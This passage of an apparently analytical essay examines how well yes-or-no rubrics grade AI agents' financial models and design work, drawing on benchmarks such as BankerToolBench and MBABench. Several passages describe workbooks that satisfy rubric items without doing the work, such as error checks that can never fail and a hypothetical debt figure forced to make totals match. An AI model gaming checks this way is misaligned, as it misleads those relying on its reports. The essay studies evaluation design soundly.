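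The same trick usually didn't work in science, where items required work such as deriving a threshold energy from a physical law. Of the 300 edits that merely named an item, 195 left the reward unchanged. So the weakness depends on how an author writes the items. A grader can mark "The workbook has a price table" as met without checking that the table works. "When the grader raises the price by 10%, earnings per share change to the correct new value" tests whether the workbook calculates correctly, but it takes longer to mark because the grader has to use the workbook and calculate the right answer.

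### Items that nearly every deliverable meets

An item can be accurate and important without helping a grader tell which of two deliverables is better. For example, a rubric for a legal memo might have 20 equally weighted items, 16 of which any competent memo would meet. Every competent memo would then score at least 80%, and only the other four items could distinguish between them. If an ordinary memo and an excellent one both met those four, both would score 100%.

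Yes-or-no marking makes this worse because it gives no extra credit for doing more than an item requires. If the item is "the memo identifies the main legal risk", a memo that mentions the risk seventh in a list of twelve would get the same mark as one that explains why the risk should change the client's offer.

In the game benchmark, every agent passed nearly all of the easier L1 checks, so those checks barely distinguished the agents, even though the agents' strict success rates differed widely. Something similar may happen in law. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *JudgmentBench* that lawyers' rubric scores were much worse than their pairwise choices at recovering three intended levels of quality.

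Lau and colleagues also compared rubric scores with bankers' preferences between two unlabelled deliverables. When they paired GPT-5.4 with the much weaker Grok 4, the bankers' overall preference agreed with the scores 97.8% of the time, excluding ties. With GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were closer in quality, agreement fell to 75.9%. On formatting alone, it was 51.7%, close to chance.

These figures show that a rubric can rank distant competitors almost perfectly and still be much less reliable for close ones. Easy items don't explain the drop, because even the best agent failed nearly half of the items in this benchmark, so many of them still separated good work from bad. Other possible factors are that close pairs are harder for people to judge too, that the second group had only 30 comparisons, and that the bankers deliberately gave formatting little weight.

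How much quality beyond the listed requirements matters depends on what the client needs. A company that wants its accounts reconciled mostly needs the reconciliation to be correct. But a bank pitching against three competitors can meet every reasonable requirement and still lose the client's business.

### Is it always just a missing item?

A defender of rubrics could reply that these examples only show that somebody left an item out. The rubric could add "every calculated cell contains a formula" to catch a workbook with no formulas, and "every title agrees with the numbers below it" to catch a slide title that contradicts the figures. Fatal faults need a different scoring formula, but that doesn't require abandoning the list.

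There is evidence that a longer rubric would help. After the blind comparisons, Lau and colleagues asked the bankers about checks they might have forgotten. Many admitted that they had missed critical ones, such as whether the key values came from formulas. They had looked at the whole deliverable and still overlooked a fault that an eight-item rubric also does not cover. A longer written list would have reminded them to look for it.

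But the missing item is always easy to name afterwards. The reply succeeds only if someone can complete the list before seeing the work and the list is short enough to use.

BankerToolBench, probably the most thorough attempt described so far, developed its rubrics through repeated review rather than completing them in advance. Committees of bankers first criticised human and AI deliverables freely to find out what kinds of faults occurred, and different bankers pointed out different flaws in the same deliverable. For each task, the rubric's author then did the work personally, compared the result with a baseline agent's attempt, and wrote the rubric from that comparison. AI-drafted items and templates for common task types helped standardise the lists. The bankers spent thousands of hours on this process. At least four worked on every task, and reviews kept turning up details that the rubrics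 didn't cover until most of them had passed 100 items.

So they wrote each list after seeing similar deliverables but before seeing the ones it would grade. This compromise is sensible and fits what Shankar and colleagues observed, but a list could still miss a new agent's failures if they differ from those of earlier agents.

Each item also counts for less as a rubric gets longer. In a rubric of 150 equal items, each one is worth two-thirds of a percentage point. Weights don't help much, because a critical item with a weight of 10 is still worth only 1.3% of the total if the weights average 5. Adding items therefore reduces omissions but makes averaging errors worse. Requiring the agent to pass every item doesn't solve this, because an agent with an independent 99.5% chance on each of the 150 items would pass only about half the time.

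Lau and colleagues warn that even a deliverable that scores above 95 may not be ready for a client. This doesn't prove that the 150-item list is incomplete, because with weights averaging 5, a deliverable could miss three critical items and still score 96. Proof would require a deliverable that meets every item but that a banker would still refuse to send.

Sadler proposes that a set of criteria is sufficient only if nobody can find or create a work that is strong on all of them but isn't of high quality. (Sadler's test also looks for outstanding works that don't excel on every criterion.) The workbook full of typed-in numbers shows that the eight-item rubric fails. It isn't yet known whether the 150-item rubrics pass, because the agents were too weak to test them. The best agent met all the *critical* items on only 2% of tasks. As agents improve, evaluators could run the test cheaply by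 showing the highest-scoring deliverables to experts who haven't seen the rubric. If the experts accept them, that is good evidence that the rubric is sufficient, but not proof.

Sadler doubts that adding criteria will ever be enough. He argues that dividing a piece of work more finely makes it harder to restore whatever held it together. But he makes an exception for work whose quality consists entirely of measurable performance, such as a technical solution that has to be effective, efficient and robust. A merger model comes fairly close to that exception, because much of what holds it together is a set of links between cells, which a grader can test by changing an input.

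A rubric for a persuasive legal brief can include the item "the argument is convincing as a whole". But to mark that item as met or not met, a lawyer has to read the whole brief and form an overall judgement, which the rubric was supposed to replace.

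## What does a rubric miss in a financial model?

A financial model is a spreadsheet that shows how a company's money has moved and how it might move in the future. *MBABench* (2026), a test of agents on finance spreadsheets, describes a model as a combination of three statements. The income statement covers what the company earns and spends, the balance sheet covers what it owns and owes, and the cash flow statement covers the cash coming in and going out. The forecasts depend on assumptions the user can change, such as next year's sales growth.

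Formulas link the financial statements in a model, so higher sales growth raises profit, which adds to cash and to the owners' equity on the balance sheet. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) compares a financial model to a software repository because one wrong link affects every figure that depends on it.

### What does a senior banker check?

A senior banker who gets a model from a junior colleague needs more than the right answer, because other people will change the inputs, question the sources and reuse the file. An unclear layout can be expensive. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) cites Barclays, which bought 179 more assets from Lehman Brothers than it intended in 2008 because of an unclear spreadsheet.

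Much of the professional standard for financial models is already written down. Poeltl and colleagues note that public modelling codes largely agree on principles such as stating units and keeping the key assumptions in one place. The codes leave some conventions open, such as whether costs appear as negative numbers, and firms set those in their own guidelines.

The items in this table are invented, but they show how far each of a banker's main checks can become a yes-or-no statement.

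| What the banker checks | A possible item | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas are live | Every calculated cell contains a formula | The formula uses the wrong inputs |
| The statements balance | Assets equal liabilities plus equity in every period | One line simply absorbs any difference |
| Sources are traceable | Every input names a document and page | The document gives a different figure |
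| Assumptions are sensible | Sales growth stays between 3% and 10% | 9% is absurd for this company |
| Scenarios still work | Switching to the pessimistic case changes all three statements | A case that nobody tried breaks the model |
| A colleague can take over | Notes explain every complex formula | The notes make sense only to their author |

Live formulas and financial statements that balance make good rubric items, since a grader can test them quickly and two graders will rarely disagree. Scenarios and sources take longer to check because someone has to run the scenarios and open the source documents. It's much harder to write a good item for sensible assumptions or an easy handover, because what counts as sensible depends on the company and what counts as easy depends on the colleague taking over the model.

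### How did bankers build BankerToolBench?

BankerToolBench turned checks like these into items for investment banking. Lau and colleagues involved 502 current and former bankers, of whom 322 answered surveys, 8 gave long interviews and 172 worked on the tasks. In one survey, 193 bankers rated how often each kind of junior work comes up, how long it takes and how much harm a mistake could do. The researchers used the frequency and time ratings to decide the mix of 100 tasks, of which 37 are financial modelling, 30 are valuation and 27 are client materials.

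Task authors needed at least two years in investment banking and had to pass an assessment and take a day of training in writing rubrics. Each author adapted a real job from their time at a bank. Another banker reviewed the task and its rubric, often several times, and either of two final reviewers could send the task back.

Besides its weight, from 1 to 10 as in the merger example, every item has one of six categories:

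- Technical correctness covers the method, the key figures and whether the spreadsheet calculates properly.
- Client readiness and presentation covers polish, structure and naming.
- Instruction following covers whatever the request specified.
- Transparency and auditability covers sources and stated assumptions.
- Internal consistency covers agreement between files, tabs and slides.
- Risk and compliance covers caveats and legal disclaimers.

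Senior bankers wanted technical correctness to carry the most weight, but the exact weights barely affected the agents' ranking. When Lau and colleagues weighted all items equally, or gave critical items 100 times the weight of minor extras, no agent moved by more than one place. Changing the weights can reverse the order of two individual workbooks, but these reversals mostly cancel out across 100 tasks.

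### What did the agents score, and what did bankers think?

Lau and colleagues tested nine models in the same agent program and published the results in April 2026. GPT-5.4 had the highest average rubric score, 58.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the lowest, 29.4%. Separately from the rubrics, 21 bankers gave 172 ratings to deliverables from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and none of the ratings was "sendable as-is".

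The Decoder's headline, *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready for client delivery*, makes the panel sound much larger than it was. More encouragingly, the article reports that more than half of the bankers would use the AI's output as a starting point.

The bankers rated only AI work, so it isn't clear how a human analyst would have done on the same scale. The bankers also disagreed a lot. When one chose one of the better ratings, a second banker rating the same deliverable agreed well under half the time.

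The AI judge that marks the items is fairly accurate. Two bankers independently marked 1,356 items from 13 tasks, and a third settled their disagreements. The judge matched the settled marks 88.2% of the time, while the two bankers matched each other 84.6% of the time. This comparison slightly favors the judge, since agreeing with a settled answer is easier than agreeing with another individual. The judge matched the settled marks more often than one of the two bankers did and less often than the other.

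Its mistakes also tend to raise the score. The judge recognised 93.3% of the items that a deliverable met, but it also passed 18.6% of the items that the deliverable failed. For instruction following, that second figure was 39.6%. If $t$ is the true share of items met, the judge will on average report

$$0.933\,t + 0.186\,(1-t)$$

For this to equal GPT-5.4's 58.1%, $t$ has to be about 53%. Wrong marking may therefore have added roughly five points to the best score. (This ignores the weights and assumes that the error rates from the 13 tasks hold for all 100.)

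### Which bad workbook would meet a critical item?

One task asks for a model of Raytheon buying General Dynamics. Its rubric has 167 items, including this one, with the maximum weight of 10:

> Total Sources = Total Uses = $122,625.8mm +/- $6,130.00mm

"Sources" are the money raised for the deal, and "uses" are what it pays for. The two totals have to match, and an answer passes the item if it is within about 5% of the banker's figure.

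An agent could leave all the deal's fees out of its workbook. The request sets these at 0.5% of the purchase price plus 1% of the new debt, which comes to less than $2 billion, so the total would stay well inside the permitted range without them. The agent could also ignore the instructions on how much to borrow and set the new debt to whatever amount makes the totals equal, so they would match no matter what else was wrong. The workbook would meet the rubric item, but the buyer would borrow the wrong amount and have no money set aside for its advisers.

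GPT-5.4's workbook met this item with a total of $119,332.1 million, about $3.3 billion below the banker's figure. In the same workbook, Raytheon's balance sheet was out of balance by $1,802 million because the agent had left out minority interest, the share of Raytheon's subsidiaries owned by other investors.

But one weak item did little harm in a rubric this long, because other items caught that fault. They also caught a typed-in number where the judge expected a formula, and the workbook scored 54%. The agent's main conclusion was close to the banker's. It calculated that the deal would raise Raytheon's earnings per share by 15.2%, compared with 14.5% in the banker's model.

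Yes-or-no marking doesn't record how bad a fault is, even when the mark is right. The judge failed the Raytheon workbook on the item requiring formulas and cited a single cell as evidence. It also failed Claude Opus 4.6's valuation of Uber, which contained no formulas, on the same item. Both workbooks lost ten points, although a banker could repair the one cell in a minute but would have to rebuild the Uber file.

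### How do newer models do?

Newer models score higher on similar work, although these benchmarks are not directly comparable with one another. Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents* (2026) lists a top average score of 77.1% in September for the banking tasks in APEX-Agents, many of which need only a short answer. MiniMax ran BankerToolBench itself when it released its M3 model, but with different agent software and one of its own models as the judge.

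Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) tests agents on models that take an expert at least five hours. On 20 October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first with 76.67%. When it built workbooks from scratch, it scored 89% on formula checks, 81% on presentation and 64% on numbers. A formula passes if it points to the right cells, even if one of them contains a wrong value. An early mistake can therefore make the final valuation wrong even though every later formula passes.

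The same chain can also make a score too harsh. One wrong input may cause dozens of numerical items to fail, even though a banker who corrects that input will fix them all. This probably partly explains why Fable 5.1 scored 70% on company valuations, which are long chains of calculations, but 87% on summaries of company data, where an error usually stays in one place.

Poeltl and colleagues published a stricter test in October 2026. It has 101 tasks, the longest of which would take an experienced modeller an estimated 33 hours. Finance experts wrote one list of 129 rubric items for all the tasks and marked which ones apply to each. Every agent gets a set of house standards, like those a firm gives its staff, but doesn't see the rubric.

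Fable 5.1 in Claude Code averaged 90.1% at its highest effort setting, but an agent that returned the input workbook unchanged would score around 50%, since many items concern structure and formatting. Getting every final answer right is worth at most 10.36% of the score, so a workbook with a wrong valuation could still score nearly 90%.

The pass rule is much stricter. To pass, a workbook must get every final answer right and can fail only a few other items, with a separate limit for each of four importance levels. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex, passed 16% of tasks. The rule has to allow some failures because the AI judge wrongly fails 1.82% of the items a workbook meets. If those errors are independent, a rule that allowed none would reject about 86% of perfect workbooks, while this one rejects about 5%.

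The rule can fail a workbook even when all its answers are correct. In one task, the agent had to model a company day by day for ten years and answer 130 questions about the result. Only Fable 5.1 in Claude Cowork got all 130 right. But it had typed in the dates and the ten-year limit as fixed values, so extending the forecast took manual work, and the financial model broke when key inputs changed a lot. Each fault violates an item at the highest level of importance. The rule allows only one violation at that level, so the workbook failed.

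A senior banker would probably agree with that decision, but the rule could also reject work for trivial reasons. It allows three violations of "important" requirements, which include using the same zoom on every sheet, aligning text left, aligning numbers right and putting negative numbers in parentheses. A correct and flexible model that broke all four would fail, though a colleague could fix the formatting in minutes. Poeltl and colleagues report no pass rate for human modellers, so it's hard to say how 16% compares with the rate for normal professional work.

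### How much of the gap is plain error?

Most of the faults found in these studies are ordinary mistakes that a rubric can catch. Lau and colleagues used a language model, with some human review, to find GPT-5.4's first clear error in each failed task. Bad code or formulas accounted for 41% of the failures, faulty reasoning for 27%, giving up on a search for data for 18% and made-up data for 13%. In one merger model, an agent added cost savings to revenue. Any competent reviewer would call that wrong, and the rubric had an item for it.

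Poeltl and colleagues found that misread instructions accounted for 44% of the workbooks with wrong answers, and a lack of professional judgement for 28%. For instance, some agents repaid debt only from cash, although the company had an unused credit line. A simple comparison of answers exposed this mistake because it produced a wrong number, even though the judgement involved sounds hard to specify.

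Agents also often produced workbooks that had the right answers but failed on quality. The most accurate agent got every answer right on 59% of tasks rated medium or harder, but no agent passed more than 16% of all tasks. If that agent did at least as well on the easy tasks, at least about three-quarters of its correct workbooks failed on something else. Written items identified those failures too, so the failures don't show that the missing quality is impossible to specify.

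Some of BankerToolBench's gap came from information missing from the requests. Scores rose significantly when bankers added the conventions and formatting rules that an experienced colleague would already know. Bankers can write the same knowledge into a rubric.

The bankers' ratings also give rubrics some support. Lau and colleagues counted a rating of 4 (needs light edits) or 5 (sendable as-is) as acceptable. A deliverable that scored at least 80% on the rubric was 3.35 times as likely to get such a rating as one that scored less. A second banker was 3.68 times as likely to find a deliverable acceptable when the first banker did as when the first did not. The rubric score therefore predicted a banker's opinion almost as well as another banker's opinion did. The researchers chose the 80% threshold because it worked best on these ratings, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

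Rubric items about error checks are easier to satisfy without checking for errors properly. Poeltl and colleagues describe an agent that forecast each figure as the average of the past five years, then checked that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those years, which is always true of an average. Another agent's summary cell showed "OK" unless some check displayed the word "FAIL", so a check that crashed with an error message didn't affect it. Similar faults appeared in dozens of workbooks. All of these workbooks would satisfy an item such as "the workbook has a summary of its error checks", but a grader who put a deliberate error into the model would find the problem.

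### Whose forecast is right?

Forecasts are the hardest part of a financial model to put into a rubric item. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* describes financial models as non-identifiable, meaning that the evidence doesn't single out one correct model, and notes that code mostly lacks this property.

The Uber valuation is a good example. The request fixes the discount rate and says that the company's value at the end of the forecast should be 15 times its EBITDA, a common measure of operating profit. It doesn't give growth rates for sales or costs. The banker and the agent started from the same 2024 figures and ended up far apart:

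| | Banker's model | Agent's model |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2031 | $70.6 billion | $81.8 billion |
| EBITDA in 2031 | $9.8 billion | $20.0 billion |
| EBITDA as a share of revenue | 13.8% | 24.4% |
| Value of the business today | $84.5 billion | $174.7 billion |

The rubric requires a value within 5% of the banker's, so the agent failed that item. The agent's forecast may have been too optimistic, since EBITDA was only 8% of revenue in 2024. But unless one of the task's data files supplied growth rates, the item measures agreement with one banker's view of Uber's future, and another banker with a different view would have failed it too.

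A fairer item could test the calculation separately from the forecast. The grader would enter the banker's growth rates into the agent's workbook and check whether it produced $84.5 billion. This workbook would still have failed because it had no formulas, so its value would have stayed at $174.7 billion.

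## How does the gap look in design work, and where is it small?

Design seems to be the hardest kind of work to grade with a per-item rubric, because someone has to look at a poster and decide whether it works. A banker, by contrast, can test much of a merger model by changing an input and checking whether the right cells change.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) first tried a detailed rubric for each project when they built *Remote Labor Index*, a test of freelance projects. They report that the rubrics often didn't show whether the agent had finished the job, particularly in design, where work could meet the rubric's items and still fall below professional standards. They give no figures for this. Most other studies of design work measure how often agents fail, not whether a rubric would catch the failures.

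### Why is a good layout hard to itemise?

Visual hierarchy means that readers notice the most important thing first. It depends on contrast, so a headline stands out because everything else is smaller or more muted. A rubric item can require a 40-point headline, but readers won't notice that headline first if the price next to it is in 60-point type.

Restraint means leaving things out, but most rubric items check whether something is present, so adding a label can gain a mark and will rarely lose one. A rubric author can write an item against clutter, but a fixed limit such as "no more than five labels" will be wrong for some charts, and "the chart is uncluttered" requires the grader to make an overall judgement.

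A house style is partly a list of fonts and colours, which a grader can check in seconds. The rest is habits, such as how much explanation and white space to include in a chart. New designers usually learn these by looking at earlier work.

Fable 5.1 didn't pick them up from the samples Epoch gave it. Hong and colleagues report that the model's graphic held too much information to communicate effectively, while an Epoch designer with the same task made a clean, simple chart. Both could get full marks on a rubric with items for correct figures, labelled axes, a source and Epoch's colours. If the rubric also had an item for each extra piece of information, the cluttered version might score higher.

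Yet the same model makes basic charts that Epoch is happy to use, probably because the data and chart type determine most of the content and the model has much less to leave out.

Designers also disagree with one another about quality. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), two groups of five professional designers compared images from four image generators on criteria including typography, visual hierarchy and colour harmony. On every criterion, the designers agreed more than chance would explain, but only about as much as people agree on food or films. Judgments of typography and spatial accuracy had roughly twice as much shared signal as judgments of colour harmony, so a mark for colour harmony depends much more on who gives it.

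The designers also marked whether each image departed from the request in a major way, a minor way or not at all. This is close to an ordinary rubric item, but the most lenient designer found major departures in 3% of images and the strictest in 26%. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.14 in one group and 0.17 in the other. Agreement on the designers' rankings was slightly higher, at about 0.19. Marking departures separately didn't make the designers agree more here, although a tighter definition might have helped, since they often disagreed only about whether a departure was minor or absent.

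Disagreement on this scale limits holistic verdicts too. One art director may reject a poster that another would have bought.

### Web pages that meet nearly every criterion

In *Design Creativity Bench*, Rusia, Bhole and colleagues (2026) at Kombai, a company that makes design tools, had 15 models design web pages for 160 briefs. Each brief has a list of yes-or-no criteria covering the type of page, the content and values the brief states, a control for each action the user needs, and the correctness of any calculated figures.

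Every model met more than 90% of the criteria, and the best models met at least as many as professional designers did. Claude Opus 5.5 met the most, 99.2%, while the human designers, working from the same briefs, met 98.0%.

However, the researchers also measured how much the designs repeat themselves. The 160 briefs form 80 pairs. Both briefs in a pair have the same goal, such as an account settings page, but they are for different products with different content. A program then scores how different the two resulting designs are, with higher scores for less similar designs. (In a check on 100 pairs of designs, it scored a pair that people had labelled distinct above one they had labelled not distinct about 85% of the time.)

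The human designs for each pair of briefs scored 0.90 for variation on average, and the models' designs scored 0.58. When a model designed pages with two unrelated goals, the score rose to 0.81. So the models can vary their layouts, but they tend to reuse one when the goal is the same, even if the product is different. GPT-6 Astra met 99.1% of the criteria but had the lowest variation score, 0.47.

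No item in a brief's rubric could reveal this repetition, because a grader who sees only one design can't tell that the agent has already given someone else a similar one.

It's less clear that a client would mind the similarity. People find a settings page easier to use when it resembles other settings pages, and a hospital has no obvious reason to care that a bakery's page looks like its own, though a company paying for a distinctive brand would care a lot. The human designers also adapted designs from public galleries, so some of their variety may come from there. The criteria missed a real difference between the models and the professionals, but Rusia and colleagues didn't test whether anyone would reject the work because of it.

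### From the client's first message to the printer

A brief for a single page leaves out much of a designer's job, such as revising when clients change their minds and preparing files in the form printers need. *DRAFT-Bench* (Pan and Wang, 2026) tests five stages of design work: finding out what the client wants, exploring directions, making limited edits, revising after feedback, and handing over files for production. It compares GPT-6 Astra in Codex with Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code.

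The main test has 35 briefs. Four of them appear three times, each time with different background material, which makes 43 conditions. Astra completed all 43 and Claude completed 35. In the other eight, Claude ran past the 60-minute limit on its first turn.

Every completed run in the benchmark's core set got full marks for structure, such as whether the files exist, open and have the right format and size. A separate AI judge then checked the content against the brief. On the 28 core conditions with scores for both agents, it found at least one violated requirement in 11 of Astra's runs and 5 of Claude's, all of which would have scored 100% on a rubric that checked only structure.

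These counts are rough because the judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, and no designer has confirmed its findings. The comparison between the agents is also uneven because Astra had an image generator, while Claude had to draw everything with code.

Pan and Wang used 40 simulated clients to test how well agents find out what a client wants. Each job has seven facts to establish, four of them critical, and the client gives at most eight replies. On the 39 jobs with scores for both agents, Astra drew out 98.9% of the missing facts and Claude 98.2%. Claude still failed three jobs in which it left the specifications of the final files unresolved. These are averaging errors, because one missing fact barely lowers the overall figure, even when a designer would need that fact before starting.

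Pan and Wang warn that covering nearly every field doesn't show that the brief is usable, or that a client would accept a design based on it. The agents never designed anything for these clients, and no expert judged whether the designs in the main test were acceptable.

Some of the disputed cases depend on what the client had asked for. In one, the client's brief was to design packaging for five products once the client had picked a strategy. The client picked one and asked for a different shade of lime. Astra recoloured its sample of two packages, while Claude delivered all five and a picture of the whole range. Astra seems to have failed the brief, but it had also been told to make only the requested change.

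In another case, the brief asks for six product images after the client has chosen a direction. Both agents received the same message choosing a direction. Astra revised its overview of the design, and the judge marked the item about six images as "not applicable", saying the client had not yet chosen. Claude delivered six images, labelling one provisional because the product photo didn't show a detail it needed. The judge marked the item as violated, so Claude got the worse mark despite delivering more. At least one of the marks must be wrong, because the item applied either to both agents or to neither.

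Rubrics can also be too harsh. When Pan and Wang had an AI judge regrade some older work under revised rules, one written report's score rose from 16 to 100 out of 100. The revised rules did not require a picture, because the task called for text.

Production files again show the difference between a feature that exists and one that works. A client asks for a layer of white ink beneath some text, which printers use to keep colours visible on a dark or transparent surface. Pan and Wang opened Claude's PDF and found a separate white layer, so an item requiring one would pass. They couldn't tell from the file whether the layer was in the right place or would print properly. Astra supplied a PDF named "NOT-FOR-PRINT" and asked for an approved source file. This response would fail the item, though a cautious designer might have done the same.

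### Rebuilding a finished design

Some design work has a definite target. For example, engineers turn website and app designs drawn in a program called Figma into working pages. In *LH-Bench*, Gupta and Chandwani (2026) gave agents 33 Figma files to build from. An AI judge compared screenshots of the results with the original designs on scales from 1 to 5. Codex with GPT-5.2 Pro scored highest, at 4.27, followed by Claude Code with Opus 4.6 at 4.19.

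An expert also compared pairs of these pages without knowing which agent had built them, and rated their quality. A 5 meant the page was ready for production, and a 4 meant the basics were sound but the images and fine spacing still needed one engineering sprint, typically a couple of weeks. Even among the pages that won their comparisons, 40% scored below a 4.

Four front-end engineers wrote rubrics for the agents' working methods, also with scales from 1 to 5. All three agents tested on these did worst at extracting design tokens, which are the named colours, font sizes and spacings that a design reuses. They scored 1.66 to 2.88 on this, compared with 3.28 to 3.58 for building the page's components. A page without tokens can look right and still be awkward to maintain, because changing the brand colour means finding every place where the agent typed it in. Hard-coded numbers cause much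 the same problem in a financial model.

The AI judges also agreed with each other more when they used the engineers' rubrics. Three judges from different companies graded the same 92 runs, and their average kappa was 0.60 with the engineers' rubrics and 0.46 with rubrics written by a language model. Part of the improvement may come from having fewer rubrics, because the engineers wrote four and the model wrote eight.

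But AI judges can agree with one another and still disagree with a human expert. On individual runs, kappa between the expert and the AI judges was only 0.06 for the agents' methods and 0.08 for the finished pages. The 0.08 is the fairer comparison because the expert was judging pages. The expert and the judges did agree that Codex and Claude Code were better overall than Gemini CLI. With only one expert, it's hard to tell how much of the disagreement on individual pages came from the expert's taste.

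### Rings, animations and floor plans

The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index include 3D modelling, architecture and video. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety published examples of newer agents' work.

One client wanted to see an engagement ring with its rectangular emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise cut, an oval with two pointed ends. The agent had to supply a 3D model and photorealistic pictures in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring was far better than those of earlier models, but the Center called it unprofessional because of its "low-effort rounded prong design" (prongs are the metal claws that hold the stone).

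A rubric taken from the brief would probably ask for a marquise stone, the right dimensions, a working 3D file and pictures in both colours. A ring with poor prongs could satisfy every item. Someone who knew only the brief probably wouldn't have added an item about the prongs, but a jeweller might have, because jewellers often use V-shaped prongs to protect the points of a marquise stone.

Another client wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a recorded voiceover. Newer models produced smoother movement and matched it better to the sound. A grader can easily check the length and whether the voiceover is there, but smoothness is a matter of degree, so a yes-or-no item would hide much of the progress. The Center wouldn't have accepted Fable 5's ring, advertisement or floor plan as finished work.

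For the agents of 2025, Mazeika and colleagues sorted the faults that evaluators described in roughly 400 evaluations:

| Fault | Share of deliverables | Example | Could an item catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of basic shapes | Sometimes |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | A video of 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes | Yes |
| Corrupt or unusable files | 17.6% | An empty file | Yes |
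| Inconsistency | 14.8% | A house that changes between 3D views | Yes, if the author thinks of it |

The shares add up to 113.7% because some deliverables had more than one kind of fault. If each had at least one, no more than about 14% had more than one. Poor quality was the only recorded fault in between 32% and 46% of deliverables. In more than half, evaluators recorded only faults that a fairly ordinary checklist could have caught.

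This probably understates the quality problems. An evaluator who receives an 8-second video has little reason to comment on its colours. "Poor quality" is also a broad label that includes robotic voiceovers and working web games with unprofessional graphics.

### Where did agents already do well?

Even in 2025, agents matched or beat professionals on a small number of projects. Mazeika and colleagues list successes in advertisements and logos, report writing, code for interactive charts, and audio. The audio projects included making sound effects for a retro video game, separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment, and joining a voiceover to its opening and closing music.

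These were a few successes among many failures, so they don't show that agents could usually design a good logo. But a logo depends on taste at least as much as a floor plan does. If agents failed because they lacked taste, logos should have been among the last things they managed.

More recently, Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asked Fable 5.2 for the most impressive thing he could share with his readers. It made a video with a twist ending in one attempt, and he judged the video to be at the level of a human expert. This is one person's opinion, and no client was paying, but it suggests that the failure rates from 2025 are a poor guide to current models.

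Mollick's request also left the subject and style open, so Fable could choose something it was good at. But the tree-care company's advertisement had to fit someone else's voiceover, message and length. Agents may have more trouble with constraints they can't easily check than with creativity itself.

### What predicts failure?

The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less likely to succeed at jobs that take humans longer. Agents still couldn't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as writing down music by ear, but they produced in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

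Some failures come from inconsistencies between files, but this was the rarest of the four faults in 2025. A single page can also be inconsistent. In the web-page test by Rusia and colleagues, mismatched counts and totals in the sample data accounted for 26% of the criteria that models missed.

Exact dimensions seem to be a problem mainly when the agent has to check them by looking. The 2025 agents drew floor plans that didn't match the client's sketches, but models usually put the right values on a web page, where they can write the numbers straight into the code.

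Professional software is a more plausible predictor, because 3D models and animations often need it and reports don't. But access to the software isn't enough. For the 2026 results, the Center gave agents a desktop with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project, and they still failed most projects. Work that needs these programs is also work that an agent has to inspect by eye, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

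Unstated conventions matter too, as the ring's prongs suggest. Gupta and Chandwani normally gave agents an expert's written guide to the workflow. With the guide, 78 of 96 runs produced a site that the agent put online. When they repeated three of the tasks without it, only two of seven runs produced a site that could go online. The sample is tiny, and the guide and the grading rubrics came from the same expert material, so agents with the guide also had a better idea of what graders wanted. Examples may convey conventions less well than a written guide, since Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples when it made Epoch's cluttered graphic.

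The explanation that fits the most cases is whether an agent can check its own work. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to agents that couldn't check and correct their work, especially in architecture, games and websites. Code gives an agent clear feedback because a faulty program usually stops with an error message, whereas a badly shaped prong produces none. In the Figma tasks, agents recovered from 41 of 44 syntax and build errors, but from only one of six configuration errors, which gave vague messages.

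The Center's experience supports this explanation. It added a second agent that inspects each deliverable as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision, and reports that this improves the results. But none of these studies isolated the effect of an agent's ability to check its work, so the explanation is still a hypothesis.

### Hard for agents, or hard for rubrics?

An agent that delivers 8 seconds of an 8-minute video has failed badly, but a grader using any rubric with an item on length would notice. Rubrics work less well for logos. Agents sometimes make good ones, but it's very hard to describe in advance what a good one will look like.

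The table compares kinds of work on both questions. The last column is an estimate based on the cases above and in earlier sections, because few studies measure it.

| Kind of work | How agents have done | What an item list would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Financial models | High item scores, but few complete workbooks | Whether the forecast makes sense |
| Basic charts | Good enough for Epoch to use | Little |
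| Original graphics | Fable 5.1's was too cluttered | Hierarchy and restraint |
| Web pages from a brief | Over 90% of criteria met | Repetition from one client to the next |
| Web pages from a finished design | 60% of preferred pages passed, with repairs still allowed | Fine spacing, unless the list is very detailed |
| Packaging and print files | Files complete, some requirements in doubt | Whether the result prints well |
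| 3D models and floor plans | Published 2026 examples not acceptable | Craft, such as the shape of the prongs |
| Logos and advertisements | Some matched professionals in 2025 | Whether the design is memorable |
| Simple audio editing | Some matched professionals in 2025 | Whether the result sounds natural |

Almost no study of design reports both a rubric score and a client's verdict on the same work. Rusia and colleagues report high rubric scores but no client verdicts. Mazeika and colleagues had evaluators judge work as a client would, but published no rubric scores for the rejected work. Gupta and Chandwani report both AI scores and an expert's ratings for the same pages, and found near-zero agreement between them. That could be due to the rubrics, the AI judges that applied them, or the reliance on a single expert.

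## Can better rubrics close the gap?

If badly made rubrics cause much of the disagreement between item scores and professional verdicts, better rubrics should reduce it. To test this directly, researchers could grade the same deliverables with an ordinary rubric and an improved one, then check which score better predicts whether a professional accepts the work. Most research on improved rubrics uses less direct measures, such as how often graders agree or how many expected topics the rubric covers.

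### Why keep rubrics at all?

Chen and colleagues describe rubrics as transparent, easy to take apart and useful for models to learn from. Steunebrink (2026), in *How to Create a Benchmark*, argues that a benchmark should help diagnose what went wrong as well as give an average. On this view, bad work with a high score is a reason to fix the rubric, just as programmers write another test when a faulty program passes the existing ones.

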